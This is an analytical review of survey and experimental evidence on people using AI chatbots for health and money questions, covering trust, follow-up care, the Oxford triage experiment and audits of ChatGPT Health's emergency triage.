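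Income had no clear link with use among these parents until the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. After adjustment, the odds of use were 3.38 times as high for middle-income parents as for the poorest parents, but the size of the difference is very uncertain (interval 1.10 to 10.33).

### Are the gaps closing?

Middle-aged Americans are catching up with the young in using chatbots. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults aged 30 to 49 who used chatbots rose from 41% to 61% between August 2024 and February 2026. Among those under 30 it rose from 55% to 66%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 14 points to 5. Among those aged 50 to 64 it rose from 25% to 42%, which cut their gap with the youngest group from 30 points to 24. Use among the oldest adults grew proportionally faster than among the young, but the gap in percentage points did not shrink.

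Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over nearly doubled, from 12% to 23%. Use also rose by 11 percentage points in the youngest group, so the gap between the two stayed at 43 points. The relative gap narrowed, with the youngest going from 4.6 times as likely as the oldest to use chatbots to 2.9 times as likely.

These figures cover chatbot use for any purpose, but the trend for health looks similar. NORC found that growth was largest among adults aged 45 and over, which is consistent with its earlier 2025 survey, where nearly three in ten of that age group said they might use AI for health, according to Burke-Garcia. However, four in ten of those aged 60 and over had not used it and did not plan to, so the gap may be slow to close completely.

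It is harder to tell whether the income gap is closing, because Pew changed its questions about health between surveys and the other organisations disagree about whether a gap exists. The Financial Health Network and Gallup both found that older people use chatbots less for money questions, but their survey questions and age groups are too different to show a trend.

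## Why do people ask a chatbot, and what do they do with the answer?

People ask chatbots about their health mainly because they want a quick answer, though a sizeable minority can't afford a doctor or can't get to see one. The table compares people's reasons in the West Health–Gallup survey of late 2025 and KFF's poll of February and March 2026. Gallup asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether each reason applied to them. KFF asked people who had used it in the past year, and its figures include only those who called a reason "major". A dash means the survey published no comparable figure.

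| Reason for asking AI about health | West Health–Gallup | KFF, major reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 71% | 65% |
| Wanted more information | 71% | – |
| Curious about what AI would say | 67% | – |
| To look things up before seeing a doctor, or before deciding whether to | 59% | 41% |
| To look things up after seeing a doctor | 56% | – |
| Wanted help outside normal hours | 42% | – |
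| Had test results but had not yet discussed them with a provider | – | 28% |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | 27% | – |
| Could not pay for a visit | 14% | 19% |
| Had no time to make an appointment | 21% | – |
| Could not get to see a provider, or had no regular one | 16% | 18% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider | 21% | – |
| More comfortable looking things up privately | – | 36% |
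| Too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% | – |
| Thought AI as reliable as a provider | – | 18% |

The share of people who ask a chatbot because of cost depends on how strictly a survey defines that reason. Between 27% and 41% of Gallup's respondents did not want to pay or could not, and the figure is a range because they could give several reasons. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 43% of chatbot users said they used one to get health information "at little to no cost". That is nearly two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health, but it includes people who could easily afford a doctor and just like getting a free answer.

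Young adults are more likely than older adults to turn to a chatbot because they have trouble getting care. Among the users KFF surveyed, 38% of those under 30 said a major reason was not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Cost was a major reason for 29% of the younger group and 12% of the older group.

The reason someone asks also affects how much an answer can help or harm them. Even a mediocre answer could help a woman who can't afford an appointment, because her alternative may be a web search or nothing at all. The same answer could leave her worse off if she could see her doctor tomorrow, because she might cancel the visit.

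Outright embarrassment is less common than a wish for privacy. In Pew's survey, 35% of chatbot users, or about half of those who use one for health, said they did so to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Gallup's figure for people "too embarrassed" to raise a subject was only 18%, probably because people can feel uncomfortable about a subject without being that embarrassed. Pew also asked about any use, while Gallup asked only about the past month.

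There is less evidence on why people ask chatbots about money. *Many Consumers Turn to Generative AI for Guidance*, by the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA, summarizes a survey of more than 1,200 Americans by BestMoney, a website that compares financial products. The main attractions of AI were speed, cost and responsiveness. Quality ranked lower, and 38% found the advice too generic.

Embarrassment probably plays a part too, though the survey evidence for this is weak. Sara Rathner, a credit card expert at NerdWallet, told the San Diego television station KGTV that chatbots appeal to people because they are free and don't judge. Gallup's poll for Edward Jones divided people by how well their finances supported the life they wanted. Among those who had sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed had used AI, compared with 15% of the financially fulfilled, Kemp reports. But the stressed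 were also more than twice as likely to have asked family (43% against 19%), so many of them were willing to discuss money with people they knew. Only 14% had used a professional adviser, compared with 60% of the fulfilled, which suggests that the price of advice matters more than embarrassment.

### Trust among users and non-users

Trust in chatbots looks very low in some surveys and fairly high in others, largely because some pollsters ask everybody and others ask only users. In the Financial Health Network's 2025 survey, 12% of people trusted general AI chatbots for financial advice and 43% distrusted them, according to Walster and Waters. Friends or family were trusted by 58%, financial professionals by 57% and social media by 11%. Trust in chatbots was 15% to 18% among people under 50 and 3% among those 65 and over.

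Gallup found that at most three in ten American adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money, and 3% had a great deal. By comparison, 79% had at least some confidence in financial advisers' expertise. The 70% who don't trust AI are a share of all adults, so they can include people who use it, although Morga's headline calls them "another 70%", as if they were a separate group.

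People who use chatbots for health are much more positive about them than people who don't. In Pew's June survey, 47% of users found the answers extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. In KFF's poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not, which implies that about a third of all adults trust it. Rock Health found a similar gap, with 56% of users and 15% of non-users trusting health information from chatbots.

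In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots rated it as highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily cause this trust, since people who get poor answers may stop using it.

Even so, many people use chatbots they don't trust. Among West Health–Gallup's recent users, 33% trusted AI health information (only 4% strongly), 34% distrusted it and 33% were neutral. KFF's trust figure, 69%, is much higher, but Gallup offered a neutral answer. If KFF did not, and most people who felt neutral chose "a fair amount" of trust, the two results would be close.

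People can use chatbots without fully trusting them, because asking is easy and they are free to ignore the answer. In Pew's October survey, 48% of those who got health information from chatbots called it highly convenient, but only 18% called it highly accurate. An answer can also help someone who doubts parts of it, for instance by giving her the right medical term to look up or a question to ask her doctor.

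BestMoney reported that 82% of Americans trust AI for financial information and guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the Financial Health Network's results. Counting everyone in the Network's survey who neither trusted nor distrusted chatbots as trusting them would bring the total to only 57%. BestMoney may have surveyed unusually keen users, or its 82% may cover only the 58% who had used AI for their finances.

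### How people judge an answer

In a July 2025 experiment, American adults found the same health advice more credible when they thought it came from a human nurse than when they thought it came from AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 participants advice for fictional patients and told each one, at random, that the source was a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

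König and colleagues had found no such effect in Germany, but most of their participants overlooked the label. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source, so their result shows how people judge advice when they know where it comes from, as ChatGPT users do.

Whether the advice matched common sense affected its credibility about as much as its source did, and sometimes more. Some participants read advice telling a patient with chest discomfort to go to the emergency room, while others read advice to treat acid reflux. The researchers had designed the case so that a heart attack was unlikely and the reflux advice was correct. Participants still found the expected advice, going to the emergency room, more credible. The difference was larger for chest discomfort than for a question about diet and cholesterol. People may therefore rate an answer as helpful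 partly because it agrees with what they already thought.

How much the source affects people's trust in financial information depends on the topic. FINRA Foundation's *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar test, in which people trusted information about home ownership more when they thought it came from a financial professional. For predictions about stocks and bonds, 34% trusted the information when it was credited to AI and 33% when it was credited to a professional.

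Many users also believe they can spot a wrong answer. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false health information from AI, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. The poll did not test how well respondents could do this.

### Sharing personal information

People who use chatbots for health information are divided about sharing their own health details with them. In Pew's survey, 29% of these users were extremely or very comfortable doing so, 42% somewhat comfortable and 26% not comfortable.

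Many people who use AI for health share their medical information despite worrying about privacy. KFF found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded some of their own. Of those who had, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. They may have thought that getting their own results explained was worth the risk.

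In Rock Health's survey, 15% of people who use chatbots for health were willing to share health data with a consumer technology company, compared with 4% of non-users. But they were less willing than non-users to share it with their own health care provider (56% compared with 71%).

Financial data seems at least as sensitive. In the Consumer Reports survey of autumn 2025, 65% of people were uncomfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem. Asked which kinds of data an AI could use to help make financial decisions about them, 40% chose none of those listed, which included employment history, location and browsing history. These questions were about AI run by banks and other financial companies. People may feel differently about typing their salary into ChatGPT, since they choose what to reveal and the chatbot can't refuse them a loan.

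### What people do next

In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider. The share was lower for mental health, with 42% following up with a mental health professional.

Young adults who asked AI about physical health were less likely to follow up than users overall. KFF reports that 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about physical health, and 21% had asked and not followed up. That means about 58% of those who asked did not follow up, compared with 42% of users of all ages. For mental health, the same calculation gives about 57% for young users, almost the same as for users overall.

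Not seeing a doctor after asking a chatbot is often the right decision, for example when the question was about a healthy breakfast. To show how many people should have seen a doctor, the surveys would need to record what each person asked and how serious the problem was.

West Health–Gallup found that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, and 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. The 84% is much higher than KFF's 58%, perhaps because it includes visits people had already planned, while KFF asked whether people followed up after consulting AI.

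Many of Gallup's users thought the chatbot had helped them deal with the health system. Nearly half (46%) said it made them more confident when talking to a provider or asking questions, 22% said it helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Feeling more confident may well make an appointment more useful. The claim about avoiding unnecessary tests is much harder to accept, since a patient who skips a test usually can't know what it would have found.

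Eleven percent said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. This is a poor guide to how often chatbots give unsafe advice. People can't report a danger they didn't notice, and those who did notice may have been the least likely to be harmed. Some may also have mistaken sound but surprising advice for unsafe advice, as we would expect from the results of Landrum and colleagues.

Rock Health asked people what they had done after using a chatbot for health, and 81% had taken at least one step. The most common steps were searching for more information (42%), consulting a provider (40%) and trying a new health behaviour (32%). EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles, and most users act* adds that 22% made or changed a doctor's appointment.

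The riskiest step users took was changing their medication, which 18% had done, or about 6% of all adults in the survey. Some may have had a doctor's approval, since many users also consulted a provider. Rock Health's figure would include both stopping a blood pressure drug without medical advice and taking an antihistamine at a different time of day, though the first is far more dangerous.

### Postponed and cancelled care

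Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, asked 2,460 adults in mainland China whether advice from ChatGPT had ever caused them to postpone or cancel medical care. This question covers people who saw a doctor later than they otherwise would have, while Gallup's covers only skipped visits.

The researchers recruited volunteers through hospital websites and the messaging services WeChat and QQ from December 2024 to May 2025. The volunteers' average age was 34. The results therefore may not apply to Chinese adults in general. The question also didn't cover what was wrong with the person or how long they waited, so a cancelled appointment for a cold and a month's delay with chest pain would both count.

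People with a chronic disease had 1.42 times the odds of reporting a delay (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.86). Cai and colleagues suggest that they may settle for reassurance from AI because their condition seems stable. They may instead have more appointments to postpone. The study's definition of chronic disease was broad, covering allergic rhinitis as well as diabetes.

People who trusted AI more were slightly more likely to report a delay, with an odds ratio of 1.09 (interval 1.00 to 1.18). How often they used it statistically accounted for part of this link. But everyone answered only once, so the survey can't show that trust or frequent use came before the delay. Someone who dislikes going to the doctor may use ChatGPT more often for that reason.

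Cai and colleagues also built a simulation in which 2,460 imaginary people influenced one another's trust and delays over 14 days. Messages broadcast to everyone reduced delays slightly. The researchers based the rule for when people delay on the survey, assuming that its associations were causal, so the simulation can't confirm that they are.

### Gains and mistakes with money

In Credit Karma's August 2025 survey, 80% of people who had acted on financial advice from AI said generative AI had improved their financial situation, and 81% felt more confident about managing their finances, according to the Miami Herald. However, 52% of the same group reported a poor decision or mistake.

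The two percentages add up to 132%, so at least 32% of those who acted reported both an improvement and a mistake. A person could, for example, save on a credit card and lose money on a share in the same year. Neither figure therefore shows whether following the advice left people better off overall.

NerdWallet's survey found fewer problems. KGTV reports that one in ten respondents who had asked a chatbot about personal finance said they had received inaccurate information. People can make a mistake after an accurate answer, for example by misreading it, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between this survey and Credit Karma's. Credit Karma's respondents may have counted small regrets, and some of NerdWallet's may never have discovered that an answer was wrong.

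Kessel (2025), in *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, describes a survey by the company Pearl.com in which 19% had lost more than $100 after following financial advice from AI. In the headline, this is a share of people who took the advice, but in the summary it is a share of all Americans. The losses are also hard to interpret without knowing the gains, because shares sometimes fall no matter who recommended them.

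In BestMoney's survey, 76% had acted on AI guidance or made a financial decision based on it, and 65% of those said the result was good. The 76% must be a share of the people who had used AI for their finances, since only 58% of respondents had done so. On that reading, about half of these users had acted and said the result was good.

### Why self-reports can't show whether chatbots help

None of these surveys shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Most colds and many aching backs get better within weeks, so a large share of people who ask about them will recover whatever advice they get. Finances can also improve because of a pay rise or a good year for shares. If 80% of people who followed AI advice report an improvement, we would need to know what share of similar people who never asked also improved. If that share were also 80%, the advice would probably have made no difference,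 and if it were 90%, it might have done harm.

People also have to judge their own decisions, often before they know the consequences. A man who ignored a mole because a chatbot reassured him would be satisfied with the answer until he was diagnosed with skin cancer. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, but only 19% were very satisfied.

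Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups differed before anyone used a chatbot. Researchers call this selection. Rock Health found that the chatbot users it surveyed received more of every kind of care it asked about than non-users did, from video appointments to hospital visits, even though the two groups reported similar health and a similar burden of chronic conditions. The users also tracked their sleep, diet and exercise more, so they may have received more care because they pay close attention to their health, rather than because chatbots sent them to the doctor.

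People who use AI for health advice at least weekly are more likely to believe some false claims about vaccines, according to KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026). In its May 2026 poll, 35% of them thought it was probably or definitely true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of people who never used AI for health advice. Weekly users were also more likely to believe that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA. The differences remained after KFF adjusted for characteristics such as age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance status, but it is hard to rule out that weekly users already differed in other ways before they turned to AI.

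The BMJ Open audit suggests that chatbots are not the main source of the myths. It used questions designed to draw out misinformation, and chatbots did best on vaccines. An error common enough to raise belief by 15 points should have shown up there. Still, it can't be ruled out that chatbots are spreading the myths, especially if people ask leading questions.

Social media may be a more important source of the myths. In Pew's October survey, 61% of people who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes also got it from social media. KFF found that 37% of people who used social media for health weekly believed the autism claim, compared with 16% of those who never did. KFF doesn't list social media use among the characteristics it adjusted for.

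A rough calculation shows how much this overlap could matter. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on belief, that 61% of weekly AI users also use social media weekly for health, and that 15% of people who never ask AI do so. If weekly social media users believe the claim at a rate of 37% and everyone else at 16%, then

$$0.61 \times 37\% + 0.39 \times 16\% \approx 29\%$$

of weekly AI users would believe it, compared with

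$$0.15 \times 37\% + 0.85 \times 16\% \approx 19\%$$

of people who never ask AI. That is a gap of about 10 points, two-thirds of the one KFF found. The 15% is a guess, and Pew's 61% includes people who use social media less than weekly, so the true contribution could be a good deal smaller.

Distrust of doctors could also lead people both to believe the myths and to ask chatbots. In KFF's poll, 39% of adults who had no provider they trusted to answer their questions believed the autism claim, compared with 24% of those who had one. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine thought the AI nurse was more competent and the human nurse less competent. Insurance status would not capture this, because insured people can distrust doctors too.

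People may even use chatbots more often because they have heard a vaccine myth. A mother who has heard that the MMR vaccine causes autism might ask a chatbot about it every week until her child's appointment, and KFF's poll would then count her as a frequent user who leans towards the myth. KFF interviewed each person only once, so it couldn't tell whether she believed the claim before she started asking, or whether the answers had already made her less sure of it.

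## Do people make better medical decisions with a chatbot?

In the main randomised experiment on this question, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. They were also worse at naming what might be wrong. That experiment used chatbots from 2024. Newer models handle many written cases well, and chatbots that ask questions before answering reach the right diagnosis more often. But the studies of those chatbots measured diagnoses or users' ratings, and we still don't know whether the chatbots help people make better decisions.

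### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to act out medical cases between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten vignettes, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answer, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants read a vignette addressed to "you", chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

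The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different chatbot at least once. One chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3 and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it responds. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant completed up to two vignettes, and each group produced 600 answers.

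People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but was clearly better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to naming one in a little under half of cases.

The researchers also gave the vignettes directly to the three models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%.

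| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

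The models could identify the conditions on their own, so almost all of the participants' failure to name them arose in the conversation. But the models were often wrong about disposition even on their own. A participant who pasted the whole vignette into Llama 3 and followed its recommendation would have chosen wrongly about half the time.

On its web page for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Oxford Internet Institute concludes that "people are better off not using chatbots". That is fair for identifying medical conditions, but the experiment found no difference between the groups in the choice of care, which matters more to a patient. With 600 answers in each group, it could also have missed a real benefit or harm of five or six percentage points.

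Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though their own choices had been no better. Surveys that ask users whether a chatbot helped them could easily reflect the same enthusiasm.

### Where the accuracy is lost

In one vignette, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache. The doctors wrote it as a case of subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and can kill within hours. Two participants described the case to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning the terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

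Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistent responses to similar messages. But only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main signs that separate a haemorrhage from a migraine. The other participant left this out, although the word "suddenly" was in the scenario they were given. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, the symptoms described to GPT-4o suggested a possible emergency, since a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

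In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, so in at least nine the chatbot never got all the information it needed. One participant with the gallstones vignette did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which pointed to gallstones.

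The chatbots made mistakes too. In one conversation, a chatbot advised someone in Britain to call part of an American phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, though they had little to do with the problem. Some users recovered from such errors. Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant redirected it and reached the right answer.

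Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, participants went on to name one only about half the time at best. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had chosen at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

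*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 people thought aloud while using GPT-4o on invented health problems. They constantly had to decide what to ask, whether the reply made sense and when to believe it. This is hard, and someone who knew enough medicine to do it easily would have less need of the chatbot.

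In the Oxford experiment, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants wrote one down afterwards only 34% of the time. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, by family physician Lin, mistakenly gives 34% as the rate at which the chatbots diagnosed correctly when people used them. The distinction matters for improving chatbots because better questions would help them mention a relevant condition more often, while clearer, shorter answers would help people name it afterwards.

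Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted their result. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the participants using it scored below 20% in the study. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, the simulated patients chose the right disposition either every time or never, whereas real people varied. Many later tests of medical chatbots use simulated patients or messages written by researchers, so they may also miss problems that arise with real users.

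### Limits of the experiment

The participants were paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill, and it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. Real patients have more reason to be careful and can check for other symptoms when asked, such as whether it hurts to breathe in. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have no clear description of their symptoms to read from.

The scoring was strict. Choosing urgent primary care when the doctors had chosen a routine appointment counted as wrong, although the patient would probably come to no harm. Underestimating the urgency is more dangerous, and participants tended to do this with or without a chatbot. Most of the vignettes described common conditions, which the NHS website covers well. A chatbot might help more with a rare disease, or in a country where a search leads to worse websites.

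Critics will object first to the age of the models, which is a common problem in this field. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated large language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, which is about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). This lag grew by about four points a year.

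The true gap may be smaller. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that did give a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. But these figures measure the gap at the time of testing, and the models are older by the time anyone reads the paper. Bean and colleagues tested widely used models in the autumn of 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the results 16 months later. In more than half of the abstracts in the audit, the conclusions were about "AI" in general, which makes it easy to forget which model was tested.

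Gringras and Salahshoor add that a result from an old model can still hold. GPT-4o by itself named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the vignettes, so a model with more medical knowledge could improve on that by only about five points. Its disposition score of 64.7% leaves much more room for improvement. A newer model could also help by asking better questions, or by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. Whether current chatbots do this has to be tested, and most tests of newer models have left out the users.

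### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The best known of these tests, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), began on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood test results, which made 60 vignettes. They created 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone else had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

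For half of the vignettes, three doctors had agreed on a single right answer. Among these, ChatGPT Health did well on cases of medium urgency. It was right in 93.0% of cases where the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and in 76.9% where the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. It did badly on the least and most urgent cases. It told 64.8% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. In 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

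The 51.6% figure that made headlines comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Each appeared in two vignettes with 16 variants.

| Emergency | Responses | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (supplementary test) | 128 | 0 |

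Pooling all six emergencies gives an undertriage rate of 17%, but that isn't the true rate either, since it depends just as much on which illnesses the researchers chose. The finding is better described as a weakness in emergencies where the patient looks stable but is getting worse. The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health called his slightly high carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

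ChatGPT Health was worse at recognising ketoacidosis when it had test results. It sent all 16 patients who described only their symptoms to the emergency department, but recommended care that was not urgent enough for 5 of the 16 who also gave laboratory values. In its explanations, it called the condition "mild" or cited other, reassuring values. Across all the vignettes with a single right answer, however, test results raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because negative results led the chatbot to recommend less urgent care for people who had nothing serious.

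Some summaries overstate the effect of comments from family and friends. These comments made no significant difference where there was one right answer. Where two neighbouring levels of care were both reasonable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and most of the recommendations stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable. Race and sex had no clear effect, but the study was too small to rule out a difference that would matter.

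The results for suicidal patients are more worrying. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with the number of a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his feelings, but in none of 16 when he also mentioned normal blood tests, which don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide. In a wider set of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four.

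ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, so the study doesn't show what OpenAI's best model could do. But it tested what users would get, which is more relevant to their safety.

### The dispute over the test format

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access at the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues sent a single message each time, with a prompt that required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

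Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested how much this exam-style format mattered. They used 17 cases of their own and five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time with the exam-style format, and 70.1% of the time when the messages were written the way a patient might type them and the answer was unrestricted.

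The effect on the asthma case was much larger. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. The two Claude models got every trial right in both formats.

This is good evidence that a forced choice can make a chatbot look worse than it is, but the title claims more than the results support. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the exact prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used for the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 trials, even though it had to pick one of four letters. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 16 of 32. Removing the exam instructions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others. The effect of the format clearly depends on the model and the wording of the case, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

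The study has two further weaknesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, because it was not available in Australia. They also used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models being tested, to decide which level of care each free-text answer recommended. A long answer may advise seeing a doctor tomorrow, but going to hospital if breathing gets worse. The grader has to choose one as the main recommendation, and a reader who is short of breath might choose the other.

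Other audits have found fewer missed emergencies in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models triaged 89% of cases correctly. Half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. ChatGPT Health scored 84.6% in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026), but 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrications. The paper's percentages are all consistent with a test of only 39 cases, so the score is not very precise.

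All of these studies measure the quality of the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would get even worse results than the vignettes did, because people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that nobody can know in advance whether real users would do worse, because a real chatbot can ask for missing information. The Oxford experiment supports Ramaswamy and colleagues, at least for 2024 models. Its chatbots could ask questions, but they still mentioned a relevant condition much less often when talking with participants than when given the whole vignette.

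An audit without users also can't show what the patient would have done without the chatbot. Telling a man with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor the next day is wrong, but it may help him if he would otherwise have gone to bed, and it could kill him if he would have gone straight to hospital.

### Chatbots that ask first

People leave out important symptoms largely because they don't know which ones are important. Doctors deal with this by taking a history. An obvious improvement is for chatbots to do the same, but many current models don't by default. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed cases to 11 models in stages and checked whether each reply suited what the patient had disclosed so far. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on what to do, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the replies where that was the right step. More often, they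 recommended some kind of care too early.

Chatbots can give dangerous advice when they don't ask about a patient's medical history. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), a patient wrote that he was throwing up and thought he might have food poisoning. He later mentioned that he took insulin and had skipped a dose, which suggests ketoacidosis, a diabetic emergency. OpenAI's model first suggested bland foods such as toast and bananas. None of the three models asked in its first reply whether he had a chronic illness or took any medicines, so a patient who stopped reading there might not have sought care.

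The researchers then gave the models a short instruction to ask the most important questions before offering advice. This reduced the number of first replies containing home-care advice from 9 in 12 tests to none, but only one of the three models then asked about chronic illness or medicines in the vomiting case. The study used four vignettes and no real patients, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

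Google has tested the idea on people with their own health questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 33 Americans while they used early versions of a chatbot that asks for context. Participants valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. The researchers used the participants' comments to build Wayfinding AI, a modified version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It asks its questions in one column and shows its best answer so far in another.

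In the final study, 130 people discussed a question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, spending at least three minutes with each. The researchers randomised the order and did not tell participants which was which. Participants preferred Wayfinding AI for how helpful it was, how relevant its questions were, how well it fitted their situation and how efficiently it got them to useful information.

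Only Wayfinding AI had the second column, so the questions may not explain all of the difference in participants' opinions. More importantly, the study measured only their opinions of the conversation. It told them not to act on what they read and didn't check whether they understood their problem better afterwards.

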